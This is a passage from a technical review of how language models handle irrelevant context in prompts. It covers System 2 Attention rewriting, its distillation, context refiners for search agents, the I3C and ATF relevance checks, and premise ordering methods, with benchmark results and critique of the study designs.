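These percentages are consistent with a total of 600 answers, probably 200 questions with each of the three kinds of opinion. If so, a score near 80% has a standard error of about 1.6 points. The 1.7-point gap between the rewrite and the oracle could then easily be due to chance, but the 8.6-point gap between the rewrite and the instruction is too large to be. Adding "Let's think step by step" did not help.

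The test favours rewriting because every opinion follows one of three fixed templates and the instruction states what kind of text to remove. Someone who doesn't know what distractors to expect would have to use a more general instruction, like the one for maths problems.

The gains on GSM-IC were smaller. Rewriting raised accuracy from 51.7% to 61.3% when the distractors were on the same topic as the problem, and by about 12 points when they were drawn at random. Both results are averages over three runs. The instruction to ignore irrelevant text had brought no consistent gain.

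The paper shows the oracle accuracy on GSM-IC only as a bar in a chart, so the exact share of the lost accuracy that rewriting recovered is unclear. Since the oracle can't exceed 100%, distractors on the same topic lowered accuracy by at most 48.3 points. Rewriting recovered 9.6 of those points, or at least about 20%. The true share is probably well above this minimum, because LLaMA-2-70B-chat would also get some problems wrong without distractors. Even after the rewrite, the model missed nearly four in ten problems.

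Some of the gain may come from clearer wording. In Mary's problem, the original question was "how many does Mary have in total?", right after a sentence about books. The rewrite asked how many pieces of candy she has. In *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested rephrasing on questions that contain no distractor. When LLaMA-2-70B-chat rephrased the question before answering, its accuracy at joining the last letters of given words rose from 30.0% to 44.5%. Weston and Sukhbaatar report no results for rewriting GSM-IC problems without distractors, so we can't separate the effect of clearer wording from that of removing the distractor there.

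### Removing the distractor or outweighing it

Weston and Sukhbaatar tested a version that keeps the original prompt alongside the rewrite. Its second call contains the user's full message, labelled "possibly biased", then the rewritten context, then a request to answer from that context. This version was 74.5% accurate, compared with 80.3% for the rewrite alone. From this they draw the strong conclusion that attention must be "hard", meaning that irrelevant text must receive no weight at all.

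Including the original text is the most likely cause of the drop. The version that includes it also lacks the closing sentence about answering in an unbiased way, but this probably accounts for little of the gap, since rewriting without that sentence did only slightly worse than the full method. A version that did not separate the context from the question also did only slightly worse.

But the result doesn't show that removal is necessary. With the opinion still in the prompt, the model regained 61% of the lost accuracy, so a clean copy can partly offset a distractor. The experiment tested only one layout and one model from 2023, and a better layout or a model better at following labels might regain more.

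### What a rewrite can lose or change

Rewriting can delete a fact that the answer needs, and the second call cannot recover it. Keeping the original alongside the rewrite guards against this, but it lowered the score on TriviaQA by 5.8 points. Whether the safeguard is worth that loss depends on how often the model deletes something important, which Weston and Sukhbaatar did not measure directly.

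Rewriting also removes helpful hints. A user's correct suggestion is strictly a distractor, because the question has the same answer without it, but it is also evidence about the answer. When the suggestion was correct, the model scored 92% with only the instruction to be unbiased, ten points above the oracle, and about the same as the oracle with rewriting. When the suggestion was incorrect, the model scored 38% with the instruction and only slightly below the oracle with rewriting.

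Which method is better therefore depends on how often the user is right. If rewriting matches the oracle's 82% except when the suggestion is incorrect, its overall score implies about 77% in that case. Among users who suggest an answer, the instruction would then do better than rewriting when more than about 80% of the suggestions are correct. Expert users would have less reason to ask, but their suggestions may well be correct that often.

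Models can make mistakes when copying long passages. Weston and Sukhbaatar noticed that weaker models sometimes cut off the end of a long text, such as a poem, but they did not measure how often. Copying also takes a lot of computation, because the model has to generate every sentence it keeps. Weston and Sukhbaatar suggest that the model could instead list only the parts to leave out, or refer to long sections by their headings. Ordinary software could then assemble the new prompt from the original text, which would also reduce copying errors.

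Another way to avoid miscopying is to select whole sentences. Candussio's (2026) master's thesis, *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness*, does this for questions that require combining several passages, keeping the sentences that most influence the model's output. But influence is a doubtful measure of relevance when there are distractors, because a distractor that changes the answer is also influential. The experiments supplied passages relevant to the question, so they do not test how well the measure handles distractors.

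A rewrite can even change the task. In another experiment, users asked for comments on an argument and said that they liked it, disliked it, had written it or had not written it. One user wanted brief comments on an argument they had written about renewable energy, but the rewrite replaced this request with general questions about the limits of renewable energy and the difficulties of adopting it. This would probably disappoint someone who wants feedback on a draft.

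The scores in this experiment don't penalise such a change much. GPT-4 rated the average quality of the answers at 4.6 out of 5 with rewriting and 4.7 without. It also rated their sentiment from −5 to 5, and the objectivity score was 5 minus the absolute value of that rating. Rewriting scored 3.82, the original prompts 2.23 and the oracle prompts 3.0. Rewriting probably beat the oracle because it toned down the arguments as well as removing the user's remark. (The paper describes the improvement as 57.4%. This matches the fall in average sentiment strength, from 2.77 to 1.18. The objectivity score itself rose by 71%.)

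Finally, the rewriter can be distracted too, because the model that writes x′ reads the full prompt with the same soft attention that causes the original errors. The method can still help if deciding which sentences matter is easier than solving the problem. That seems plausible for Max's books but less plausible for the clause about Oliver's small kiwis. A model that would subtract the five kiwis would likely copy them into x′, and the second call would then receive them under a heading that presents them as relevant.

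### Training the rewriting step into the model

Weston and Sukhbaatar suggested training a model to produce the improved answers directly, and Yu and colleagues did so the following year. They ran the two-step method on TriviaQA prompts that contained opinions, without using the correct answers. For each prompt, they sampled up to 20 answers and kept the one most consistent with the rest. They then discarded the rewrites and fine-tuned LLaMA-2-70B-chat to produce the chosen answer from the original prompt. The run was short, at 350 steps of about 23,000 tokens each.

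| Method | Accuracy with opinions (%) | Accuracy without opinions (%) | Tokens generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 51.6 | 73.8 | 165 |
| Two-step rewriting | 76.0 | 69.3 | 147 |
| Fine-tuned model | 81.3 | 78.6 | 56 |
| Fine-tuned, answers not filtered | 78.6 | 75.3 | 58 |

The second row shows that rewriting lowers accuracy by 4.5 points on prompts without an opinion, a loss that is rarely measured. If the loss comes entirely from rewrites that damaged the question, this happened to about one in sixteen of the questions the model would otherwise have answered correctly. Rewriting raises accuracy by 24.4 points on prompts with an opinion, so it improves overall accuracy if more than about 16% of prompts contain one.

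Oddly, with rewriting, accuracy was 6.7 points higher on prompts with opinions than on prompts without them, although a perfect rewriter would produce the same text in both cases. The rewriter may have left in some correct suggestions, or the two test sets may contain different questions. The baseline is also well below the 62.8% that Weston and Sukhbaatar measured, so results from the two papers aren't directly comparable.

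The fine-tuned model was right more often than the rewriting method that had produced its training data, on both kinds of prompt, while generating about a third as many tokens as the original model. This is good evidence against the claim that attention must be hard, because the fine-tuned model has ordinary soft attention and reads the full prompt, including the opinion, whereas the model it beat read only the rewrite.

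It is less clear that the model learned to ignore opinions specifically. Its accuracy also rose by 4.8 points on prompts without opinions, so some of the gain must come from getting better at the questions or at the expected form of answer. On the last-letter task, fine-tuning the model on its own most common answers, without any rephrasing, raised accuracy from 30.0% to 69.5%. The TriviaQA results include no such comparison, so we can't tell how much the rewrites contributed.

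This approach may not work for maths. Yu and colleagues tried a similar method on chain-of-thought reasoning and could not train a model to answer complex maths problems directly, without writing out its reasoning. They tested the distilled rewriting step only on factual questions, which have short answers that the model has often already learned.

### Context refiners for search agents

An agent that searches the web adds pages to its prompt after every query, and much of the text that builds up is irrelevant. Developers of such agents have therefore made the rewriting step a separate component, usually called a refiner, which condenses the search results before the main model reads them.

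An early example is *Refiner* (2024), a small model trained to extract the parts of retrieved documents relevant to a question. Five larger models generated candidate training data, deciding how much context to keep around each useful passage, because copying a fixed number of sentences would bring in irrelevant text. A single model sometimes left out necessary context or filed a passage under the wrong section, so the final training data used the best of the five outputs for each segment.

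Refining is harder for an agent than for a single question, because a page that looks irrelevant now may matter three searches later. In *InfoFlow* (2025), the refiner receives the overall question q, the current search query q_j and the retrieved evidence e_j, and returns a short summary:

summary_j = F(q, q_j, e_j)

Including the overall question q in the refiner's input lets the refiner keep facts that help answer q even if they don't answer the current query. In a test with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model as the main agent, adding a refiner of the same size raised the success rate by 5.0 points and shrank the main agent's context from 2,372 to 1,310 tokens. Total computation doesn't shrink by the same amount, because the refiner still has to read all the evidence and write the summaries.

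The main model and the refiner also have to work well together. *AgentCPM-Explore* (2026) notes that information can be lost because the agent may ask for the wrong thing or the summariser may fail to extract what the agent asked for. The paper warns that if either problem persists, further reinforcement learning can make the agent worse. To address both problems, the agent learns from the success or failure of whole tasks to write requests that the summariser can follow, and a 4-billion-parameter summariser learns to extract information by training on a stronger model's outputs.

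Reinforcement learning can also train the refiner. *Escaping the Context Bottleneck* (2026) uses a separate model to manage the context and trains it with a variant of GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a method that scores each sampled attempt against others at the same prompt. The system, ActiveContext, reached 34.9% on the DeepSearch benchmark and consistently did better than agents that kept their full context. Giving the agent a record of a similar task it had completed successfully also worked well, even though this made the prompt much longer, so irrelevant text is not the only thing that limits these agents.

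*Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025), a survey, describes two agents that rewrite their own context. AutoRefine writes short notes on the documents after each search. MEM1 replaces its whole history with a compact summary that it rewrites at every step, so its prompt stays about the same length however long the task runs. According to the survey, AutoRefine's notes preserve the crucial evidence, but an agent can only guess what will be crucial. If MEM1 leaves a fact out of its summary, it loses that fact unless it finds it again.

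*ARC* (*Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics: ACL 2026*) tries to catch such mistakes by having the agent monitor its working context and reorganise it when it detects that the context has degraded or no longer fits the task. With the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, accuracy on BrowseComp-ZH, a benchmark of difficult web searches in Chinese, was up to 11 points higher than with passive compression. Because passive compression also shortens the context, this comparison doesn't show how much irrelevant text had reduced accuracy.

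Some of the benefit requires no training. In *Test-Time Strategies for More Efficient and Accurate Agentic RAG*, a paper from a student workshop at the same conference, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave an existing search agent, Search-R1, an extra step that processes retrieved text. The share of answers that exactly matched the reference rose by 5.6%, and the agent needed 10.5% fewer turns, though the additional model calls in the new step offset part of that saving.

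A refiner that knows a lot can also add information that isn't in the sources. *QREF* (2026) has one component that rewrites the agent's search queries and another that removes off-topic pages from the results. Its rules forbid the query rewriter from adding outside knowledge or a hidden answer. The same rule would make sense for System 2 Attention, because a model that has already guessed the answer could write its guess into x′ and then treat it as given.

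It is hard to tell how much of the gain from refiners comes from reduced distraction, because refining also shortens the prompt and leaves room for more searches. A useful control would cut the retrieved text to the same length without regard to relevance. If the refiner still did better, the difference would come from which text it kept.

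## Checking each condition for relevance before solving

A model that rewrites a whole problem in one pass can drop a sentence without explaining why. Two methods from 2024 instead have the model explicitly judge whether each part of the problem matters for the answer. I3C (Identify and Ignore Irrelevant Conditions) puts these judgements before the unchanged problem as a warning, while ATF (Analysis to Filtration Prompting) deletes the parts the model judged irrelevant.

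### How I3C works

Wu, Shen and Jiang (2024), in *Instructing Large Language Models to Identify and Ignore Irrelevant Conditions*, argue that the general instruction to ignore irrelevant information fails because it doesn't specify which information that is. Their method produces a specific instruction for each problem:

1. A simple rule cuts the problem at full stops and takes the last sentence as the question q. It cuts sentences with several quantities again at the commas. The result is a list of conditions c_1 to c_n, each with at most one quantity.
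2. SimCSE, a much smaller language model, turns each condition and the question into a vector, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar vectors. Each condition then gets two scores, its average similarity to the other conditions and its similarity to the question:

   s_i^(c) = (1/(n − 1)) Σ_{j≠i} cos(c_i, c_j)

   s_i^(q) = cos(c_i, q)

Here cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. A condition becomes a candidate if either score is below 0.5.
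3. The large model reads the full problem once for each candidate and answers whether that condition is relevant to solving it.
4. All the verdicts go in front of the problem, followed by a sentence telling the model to consider them and ignore the irrelevant conditions. If there are no candidates, the general instruction takes their place.

In one of the paper's examples, an actress, Megan, had the lead in 80% of her work and acted in 100 plays. Tom bought tickets for 300 plays. The question is how many times Megan was not the lead, and the answer is 20. When prompted only with "Let's think step by step", the model correctly subtracted 80 from 100, but then brought in Tom's 300 plays and got the answer wrong.

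Using I3C, the model judged whether two conditions, the 80% and Tom's tickets, were relevant. It called the 80% relevant, but it also tried to solve the problem and got 60 after applying the percentage to Tom's 300 plays. In its verdict on the tickets, it called them irrelevant and got 20. With both verdicts in the prompt, its final answer was 20.

The similarity step does little filtering. It sent 98.6% of the irrelevant conditions to the large model, but only by sending two thirds of all conditions, about 2.18 per problem. Checking every condition would take only about one more call per problem. Similarity may also be a poor guide to relevance, since it flagged Megan's 80%, and a distractor written to match the topic could score well. When Lee and colleagues used a model to filter reference documents, they told it to check that a document helps the reasoning and doesn't just share keywords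 with the question. They also gave the model the correct answer, so their check is useful only for preparing data.

### Where I3C's gains come from

Wu and colleagues tested I3C on 1,000 two-step problems from GSM-IC and 1,000 longer ones. The table gives percent accuracy first without I3C, then with it.

| Model | Prompt | Two steps | More than two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | "Step by step" | 70.7 → 84.7 | 62.5 → 71.4 |
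| text-davinci-003 | General instruction | 82.4 → 84.7 | 64.3 → 71.3 |
| text-davinci-003 | Complex exemplars | 75.3 → 87.1 | 66.5 → 83.6 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | "Step by step" | 87.0 → 92.7 | 82.0 → 88.6 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | General instruction | 89.2 → 92.9 | 84.4 → 89.1 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Complex exemplars | 84.3 → 91.7 | 83.0 → 88.6 |

I3C improved accuracy in every row, but the general instruction alone produced part of the gain. On two-step problems with text-davinci-003, that instruction provided 11.7 of the 14 points that I3C added to the plain "step by step" prompt. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, it provided a little over a third of the gain. The paper doesn't report accuracy on the same problems without their distractors, so it is unknown how much of the accuracy lost to distractors I3C recovered.

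Much of I3C's gain probably has nothing to do with distractors. SingleEq is a set of simple maths problems in which Wu and colleagues found no irrelevant conditions. On these problems, I3C raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy with the "step by step" prompt from 90.3% to 97.8%, a larger gain than on either set of GSM-IC problems.

The verdicts suggest why. In another example, James buys six T-shirts at 50% off, the shirts cost $20 each, and Emma earns $10 an hour at the mall. James should pay $60 in total. Given the general instruction, the model correctly called Emma's salary irrelevant but answered $120 because it treated $20 as the discounted price. With I3C it answered $60, but two of the three verdicts in the prompt already contained the worked-out answer.

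The verdicts can therefore serve as draft solutions as well as warnings. This would also explain why I3C's largest gain came with a prompt that called for an immediate answer without reasoning. With that prompt, text-davinci-003 went from 22.8% to 82.6% on two-step problems. Shortening each verdict to "relevant" or "irrelevant" would be a good control, because it would keep the warnings but remove the draft solutions.

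I3C was about as accurate as a majority vote over ten samples and took between a half and a quarter of the time. The time saving is roughly what you would expect from making about three calls per problem instead of ten. If the relevance verdicts work partly as drafts, comparing I3C with a vote over three samples would be more informative.

A weak model's judgments about which conditions are relevant can lower its accuracy. Wu and colleagues also tested I3C on UL2-20B, an open model with 20 billion parameters. With handwritten exemplars in the prompt, I3C raised the model's accuracy by 7.6 points on two-step GSM-IC problems and by 0.5 points on longer ones. On GSM8K, where only 6.2% of problems contain an irrelevant condition, I3C lowered accuracy by 3.0 points.

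The similarity scores have a second use, which is choosing exemplars. A variant called I3C-Select ranks training problems by a confusion score,

conf(Q) = [(1/n) Σ_i cos(c_i, q)]^(−1)

which is high when the conditions have little in common with the question. The eight highest-ranked problems, with solutions that the model wrote itself, go into the prompt after the verdicts. GPT-3.5-Turbo then reached 96.0% on two-step problems and 94.1% on longer ones. With these exemplars but no verdicts it scored 92.7% and 89.5%, about the same as with verdicts and no exemplars.

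I3C-Select also scored higher than the other prompts on SingleEq and GSM8K, so there is no sign of the harm to clean problems that Qiu and colleagues found with distractor exemplars. But the two kinds of exemplar may differ considerably, because a problem with a high confusion score doesn't necessarily contain a distractor.

### ATF and the GSMIR dataset

Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Large Language Models*, considered GSM-IC too easy for GPT-3.5 because its distractors have little to do with the problems. They built their own dataset, GSMIR, by taking 500 GSM8K problems and adding to each a sentence that fits the story. Some contain an irrelevant integer, ratio or percentage, and others express an opinion. In one problem, Enrique sold 6 shirts, and the distractor is that he insists selling an average of 7 a day is the best way to maximise profit.

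ATF calls the model twice before the model solves the problem. In the first call, the model follows exemplars, most of whose text it wrote itself, to split the problem into clauses, explain why each one is or isn't relevant, and name the irrelevant information. In the second call, the model receives the problem and this analysis, and rewrites the problem without the irrelevant information. Ordinary software couldn't reliably delete that information, because the model often names it in a shortened paraphrase instead of quoting it.

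The table gives accuracy in percent on the original problems and on GSMIR.

| Model | Prompt | Clean input | Distracted | With general instruction | With ATF | Recovered share (ATF) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo-16k | Chain of thought | 77.8 | 55.2 | 43.6 | 64.8 | 42% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo-16k | "Step by step" | 77.5 | 52.4 | 45.8 | 70.2 | 71% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo-16k | Least-to-most | 75.9 | 56.7 | 52.4 | 72.4 | 82% |
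| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Chain of thought | 79.3 | 50.2 | 48.4 | 74.9 | 85% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | "Step by step" | 75.6 | 52.0 | 58.9 | 71.0 | 81% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Least-to-most | 73.4 | 56.8 | 55.2 | 69.9 | 79% |

ATF recovered around 80% of the lost accuracy in four of the six rows. A fourth type of prompt, whose exemplars show only final answers, gained about three points on each model. Its accuracy was below 30% even on clean problems, so most of its errors had causes other than irrelevant information.

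The general instruction lowered accuracy in seven of the eight combinations of model and prompt, although it had helped GPT-3.5-Turbo on GSM-IC. Jiang and colleagues suspect that the instruction makes the model discard needed facts when the distractor is close to the topic. This is plausible, but they don't count such omissions or test it on the clean problems.

### Naming a distractor and still using it

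Jiang and colleagues also asked the model whether each GSMIR problem contained irrelevant information and, if so, what it was. The model correctly identified the distractor in up to 74.9% of cases. The researchers then looked at the problems that the model had solved in their original form but failed with the distractor. Of the 538 such errors with chain of thought, the model could identify the distractor in 378 (70.3%) when asked. Of the 304 with answer-only exemplars, it could do so in 232 (76.3%).

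The 538 errors can't come from 500 test problems. The paper reports that ATF missed 421 distractors (21.1%), which implies about 2,000 problems. Jiang and colleagues wrote four templates for the added sentences, so they may have used each base problem four times.

If the total is 2,000, the model could name the distractor in about 1,500 problems, and it made distraction errors on about 25% of those. It made them on about 32% of the other 500 or so, so being able to name the distractor helped surprisingly little.

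The evidence doesn't fully support Jiang and colleagues' conclusion that models can't exclude irrelevant information on their own. The model named the distractor in a separate call, when asked a question that suggested there might be one. Nothing prompted it to look for a distractor while solving the problem, so it may not have checked, rather than found the distractor and failed to exclude it. A direct test would have the model name the distractor and then solve the unchanged problem in the same response.

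The analysis step in ATF raised the identification rate to between 78.9% and 79.6%. Jiang and colleagues claim that the distractors it missed were mostly weak, because the model still solved 44.8% to 56.9% of the problems that contained them, depending on the prompt. But the model solved 50.2% to 56.8% of all GSMIR problems with the same prompts alone, so the missed distractors seem to be about as harmful as the rest.

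### A warning or a deletion

Wu and colleagues compared deleting the conditions that I3C identified as irrelevant with warning the model about them. On two-step problems, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 87.0% with neither, 89.2% with deletion and 92.7% with the warning. On longer problems, it scored 82.0%, 84.8% and 88.6%, respectively.

A warning about irrelevant conditions can still lead to the correct answer when the model has wrongly labeled a relevant condition as irrelevant. In one example, a cobbler mends 3 pairs of shoes an hour, works 8 hours a day from Monday to Thursday, and works from 8am to 11am on Friday. A distractor mentions Tom's umbrella repairs. The cobbler mends 105 pairs a week, but the model labeled both the umbrellas and the Friday hours irrelevant. Deleting the Friday hours changed the problem's answer to 96, and the model incorrectly answered 24. With the warning, the model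 used the Friday hours despite that label and answered 105.

This comparison is somewhat biased toward the warning, because the deletion version also removes the reasoning in the verdicts. But deletion did better in Weston and Sukhbaatar's TriviaQA test, perhaps because their prompt labelled the original text only as possibly biased, without identifying the misleading part.

In ATF's analysis step, the model rarely marked a needed fact for deletion. It named something other than the distractor in only 2.2% of cases, and in 18.9% it found nothing irrelevant. However, Jiang and colleagues tested ATF only on problems that contained a distractor. False alarms could be more common on problems without one, because anything the model named would be wrong.

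They also tested only one distractor at a time. If a model found each distractor independently with probability 0.789, it would find all the distractors in a problem about half the time when there were three, and only 3% of the time when there were fifteen. Yang and colleagues used puzzles with up to fifteen distractors, and accuracy fell more steeply with each added distractor when the solution took more steps. A few missed distractors could therefore matter most on problems with many steps.

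### Relevance checks on later models

There seems to be no published test of I3C or ATF on the leading models of 2026, but recent work covers the two abilities these methods rely on. Models can now easily identify the relevant statements in short deductions. *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a competition in which systems judge whether a conclusion follows from its premises. Two of the four tracks add irrelevant premises such as "The sky is blue" and require systems to pick out the relevant ones.

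In *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), a language model picked out the premises a conclusion needed in English with an F1 score of 98.94 out of 100. F1 penalises both missed premises and wrongly chosen ones. A rule-based parser scored 95.43, and most of its mismatches involved overlapping premises, where it is debatable which one the conclusion needs. But the language model was more easily swayed by whether a conclusion sounded plausible, so picking the right premises didn't guarantee sound reasoning from them.

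Longer reasoning gives a model more opportunity to dismiss a distractor, but also to use it. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) compared models that answer questions about images with versions trained to reason at length. The reasoning versions generally mentioned distractors more often. Some mentions were harmless, but in the failures the models treated the distractor as evidence, which the reasoning versions also did more often.

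Models can also identify which image is relevant to a question and still be distracted by the others. *Back to the Question* (2026) tested three models on questions about one image while showing them up to five others. Average accuracy fell by 3.7 points with one extra image and 13.3 with five. Some models got worse at identifying the relevant image. On CLEVR, a benchmark of simple geometric scenes, LLaVA-OV picked the right one 93.4% of the time with one extra image but only 29.8% with five. Qwen2.5-VL still picked correctly 99.4% of the time with five, yet the extra images substantially lowered its accuracy across the benchmarks.

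Telling Qwen2.5-VL which image to use did not remove the loss. This instruction amounts to an I3C warning that always identifies the irrelevant information correctly, so better identification alone would not be enough for this model. The result fits what Kukreja and colleagues found with filler text. If the same holds for maths problems, even a perfectly accurate warning will leave some of the loss, and deletion could remove it only when the model deletes the right text.

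## Putting premises in order before deduction

Deleting every distractor doesn't change the order of the needed premises, and that order affects the answer. Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-turbo problems with twelve rules, and it produced valid proofs for 30% of them when the rules were in proof order but at most 2% when they were shuffled. All the models they tested did best with the rules in proof order, so a natural remedy is to sort the premises into that order before the model reasons.

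### Sorting six rules by hand

Suppose A is true and the question is whether F is true. The prompt contains six rules:

1. If D and C, then F.
2. If A, then G.
3. If B, then D.
4. If F, then H.
5. If A, then B.
6. If B, then C.

The first step is to link each rule to the facts or other rules that supply its conditions. Rule 1 needs D and C, which come from rules 3 and 6. Rules 3 and 6 both need B, which comes from rule 5. Rules 2 and 5 need only the given fact A, and rule 4 needs F, which comes from rule 1.

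The next step is to work back from the question. Only rule 1 concludes F. It depends on rules 3 and 6, which depend on rule 5, which depends on A. This search never reaches rules 2 and 4, so we can remove them. A model that reads from the top might apply rule 2, because its condition holds from the start, but no route to F uses G. Rule 4 applies only after F is established.

Finally, list the remaining rules so that each one comes after the rules that supply its conditions:

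A is true. If A, then B. If B, then D. If B, then C. If D and C, then F.

A reader can now apply each rule as they reach it. Swapping the two middle rules would make no difference, so a problem can have more than one proof order.

### Concise and Organized Perception

*Concise and Organized Perception Facilitates Large Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (Yan, Shen and colleagues, 2023) applies this procedure to problems written in sentences. Its method, COP, has three stages.

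The first stage finds fragments, which are small groups of connected premises. The model rewrites every sentence in a common notation, so "The dog likes the cat" becomes dog(like, cat). "If someone is cold then they eat the cow" becomes a condition, X(is, cold), and a conclusion, X(eat, cow), where X can be anyone. A rule connects to any fact or rule that matches one of its conditions.

The second stage builds a "mind map" around the question. The model writes the question in the same notation, along with its opposite, because the statement may be false. The method searches backwards from every premise that could settle either version, then removes branches that can't apply to the individual in question.

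In the third stage, the method writes out the surviving premises in order from the facts to the question, and the model reasons from this rebuilt context. If several branches survive, the model receives them one at a time until it reaches a verdict.

In one of the paper's examples, the model is given 21 facts and rules about animals and must decide whether the statement "the bald eagle does not eat the bear" is true. Under one rule, anything that eats the tiger also eats the bear, and the bald eagle eats the tiger. Another rule has anything rough eating the bear, but nothing in the problem implies that the eagle is rough. COP therefore keeps only the first rule and the fact that the eagle eats the tiger, and the model correctly answers that the statement is false.

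Maths problems and ordinary prose don't fit this notation, so the model links the sentences itself. For each sentence, it writes which sentence should follow, or "None". In a problem about three trees, for instance, the height of the tallest leads to the height of the middle one, which leads to the height of the shortest. The model then picks out, in order, the sentences needed to answer the question.

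The table compares COP with an ordinary chain of thought. Each figure is accuracy in percent.

| Test | Model | Chain of thought | COP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter, up to five steps | GPT-3.5-turbo | 53.5 | 88.7 |
| PrOntoQA, five steps | GPT-3.5-turbo | 69.8 | 99.2 |
| FOLIO | GPT-4o | 60.0 | 65.0 |
| DI-GSM | Gemini 1.0 Pro | 36.4 | 55.3 |
| DI-GSM | Mistral-7B | 20.5 | 27.3 |
| DI-GSM | Llama-2-13B | 11.4 | 15.2 |
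| DI-GSM | Qwen1.5-72B | 56.8 | 59.1 |
| DI-GSM | GPT-4o-mini | 70.5 | 72.0 |

ProofWriter and PrOntoQA contain sentences that software generated from formal rules. FOLIO's logic problems are worded much more naturally. Yan and colleagues made DI-GSM, a set of 132 GSM8K problems, by shuffling the sentences in each problem and adding two or three irrelevant statements.

The gains are large on the synthetic problems and mostly small elsewhere. On FOLIO, COP answered five more of the 100 questions correctly, which could easily be chance. On DI-GSM, it solved 25 more problems with Gemini 1.0 Pro but only two more with GPT-4o-mini, the strongest model in that comparison.

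COP also outperformed LAMBADA on ProofWriter. LAMBADA, which works backwards from the question in many separate model calls, scored 72.0%, but Yan and colleagues took that score from the LAMBADA paper, so the underlying models may differ. The difference in token use is clearer, with COP averaging 2,440 tokens on five-step problems and LAMBADA 21,923.

### Information Re-Organization

In *Information Re-Organization Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Cheng, Tan and colleagues (2024) try something similar on questions about documents. Their method, InfoRE, first has the model extract the relations in the text and arrange them as an outline. For the film *Julius Caesar*, the outline lists the director, producer, production company and so on, with details about each person under their role.

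A small model based on BERT, an older language model, then prunes the outline by classifying each relation, paired with the question, as one to keep or remove. For example, if the question is where the film's producer studied or worked, the production company is a distractor. The large model answers from the pruned outline, without the original text.

Cheng and colleagues trained the pruner by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when the large model's answer matched the reference. They call the method zero-shot because the large model receives no examples. But the baselines had no component that learned from reference answers, which gives InfoRE an advantage over them.

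InfoRE was tested with Llama-2-70B, text-davinci-003 and GPT-4 on claim checking, question answering and reading comprehension, using documents that contained the needed evidence. Compared with prompting on the original text, it raised F1 scores by 2.2 to 6.3 points, about 3.5 on average. The gains were similar when both methods used "Let's think step by step".

The largest gain came with text-davinci-003 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several documents. Cheng and colleagues used this case to test the two parts of the method:

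| Version | F1 |
|---|---|
| Original text | 58.3 |
| Pruning only | 61.6 |
| Extraction only | 63.1 |
| Extraction, then pruning by similarity | 63.3 |
| Extraction, then trained pruning | 64.6 |

Extraction helped more than pruning, and the two gains partly overlap. These results don't isolate the effect of order, because an outline groups facts by subject, not in proof order. The model also sees the question while extracting, so it can already leave out irrelevant material. Pruning the 30% of relations least similar to the question barely helped, which is another sign that similarity is a poor guide to relevance.

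One model can write the outline and another can answer. GPT-4 scored 72.7 on the original text, 75.1 with outlines from text-davinci-003 and 76.5 with outlines it wrote itself.

### Separating the gain from pruning and the gain from ordering

Chen and colleagues separated the effects of premise order and irrelevant rules most cleanly, by varying the two independently. They generated the problems themselves, so they knew the correct order and which rules were irrelevant. The table gives the percentage of valid proofs on problems that need twelve rules.

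| Model | Irrelevant rules | Shuffled | Proof order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 0 | 80.8 | 96.5 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 5 | 57.2 | 80.5 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 10 | 40.0 | 57.5 |
| PaLM 2-L | 0 | 66.5 | 88.0 |
| PaLM 2-L | 5 | 38.2 | 64.0 |
| PaLM 2-L | 10 | 18.2 | 36.5 |

With five irrelevant rules, perfect sorting would help GPT-4-turbo by 23.3 points and perfect pruning by 23.6. With ten, sorting would help by 17.5 points and pruning by 40.8. The pattern is the same for PaLM 2-L. Pruning therefore matters more as the irrelevant material grows, but it can't replace sorting, which adds another 16 to 22 points even when there is nothing left to prune.

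Ordering seems to matter less in COP's ProofWriter results. COP raised GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy from 45.3% to 87.5% on problems that need five steps, and from 58.2% to 98.3% on problems that need none. The two gains are almost the same size, but problems that need no steps have no chain of rules to put in order, so most of their gain must come from pruning or from the search itself. For example, if the search finds nothing relevant to the question, the right answer is almost certainly "unknown".

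Yan and colleagues also rebuilt 196 problems from the known correct proofs. On the five-step problems, removing irrelevant premises and sorting the rest raised accuracy from 35.9% to 71.9%. They tested each change alone and conclude that the two complement each other, but they give the separate scores only in a chart.

On DI-GSM, COP was much better at pruning than at restoring the original order. It removed 313 of the 322 irrelevant statements, but the average Kendall's tau between its order and the original rose only from −0.05 to 0.43. The high removal rate partly reflects how easy the distractors were to spot, such as someone checking IDs at a cinema in a problem about saving for a phone. Kendall's tau can understate the quality of COP's ordering, because the original order is often one of several good ones. For example, the phone buyer's earnings can come in any order.

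Skipping the mind-map stage lowered accuracy on DI-GSM from 53.8% to 43.9%. That stage both selects and arranges sentences, so this test can't separate the effects of selection and ordering either.

The results suggest that explicit linking and searching matter. When Yan and colleagues prompted GPT-3.5-turbo with exemplars and asked it to sort the ProofWriter premises and ignore the irrelevant ones in a single step, it scored 53.2%, no better than with ordinary chain-of-thought prompting.

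They also examined the internals of two open models to find which input sentence most influenced the first step of reasoning. In the last layers of Qwen-14B, the most influential sentence was the correct starting premise in 80% of problems with clean, sorted premises, 60% with shuffled ones and 30% with irrelevant ones added. Irrelevant text seems to do more harm than shuffling here, although part of the difference arises because adding sentences creates more candidates for the most influential one.

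### Why not use a solver?

For formal rules, finding a proof order takes most of the effort of finding the proof. In the six-rule example, the sorted list is nearly the proof itself, and the model only has to restate it. A short program could answer the question without sorting the rules. It would keep a list of known facts and go through the rules repeatedly, adding the conclusion of any rule whose conditions hold. The first pass adds G, B and C, the second adds D, and the third adds F.

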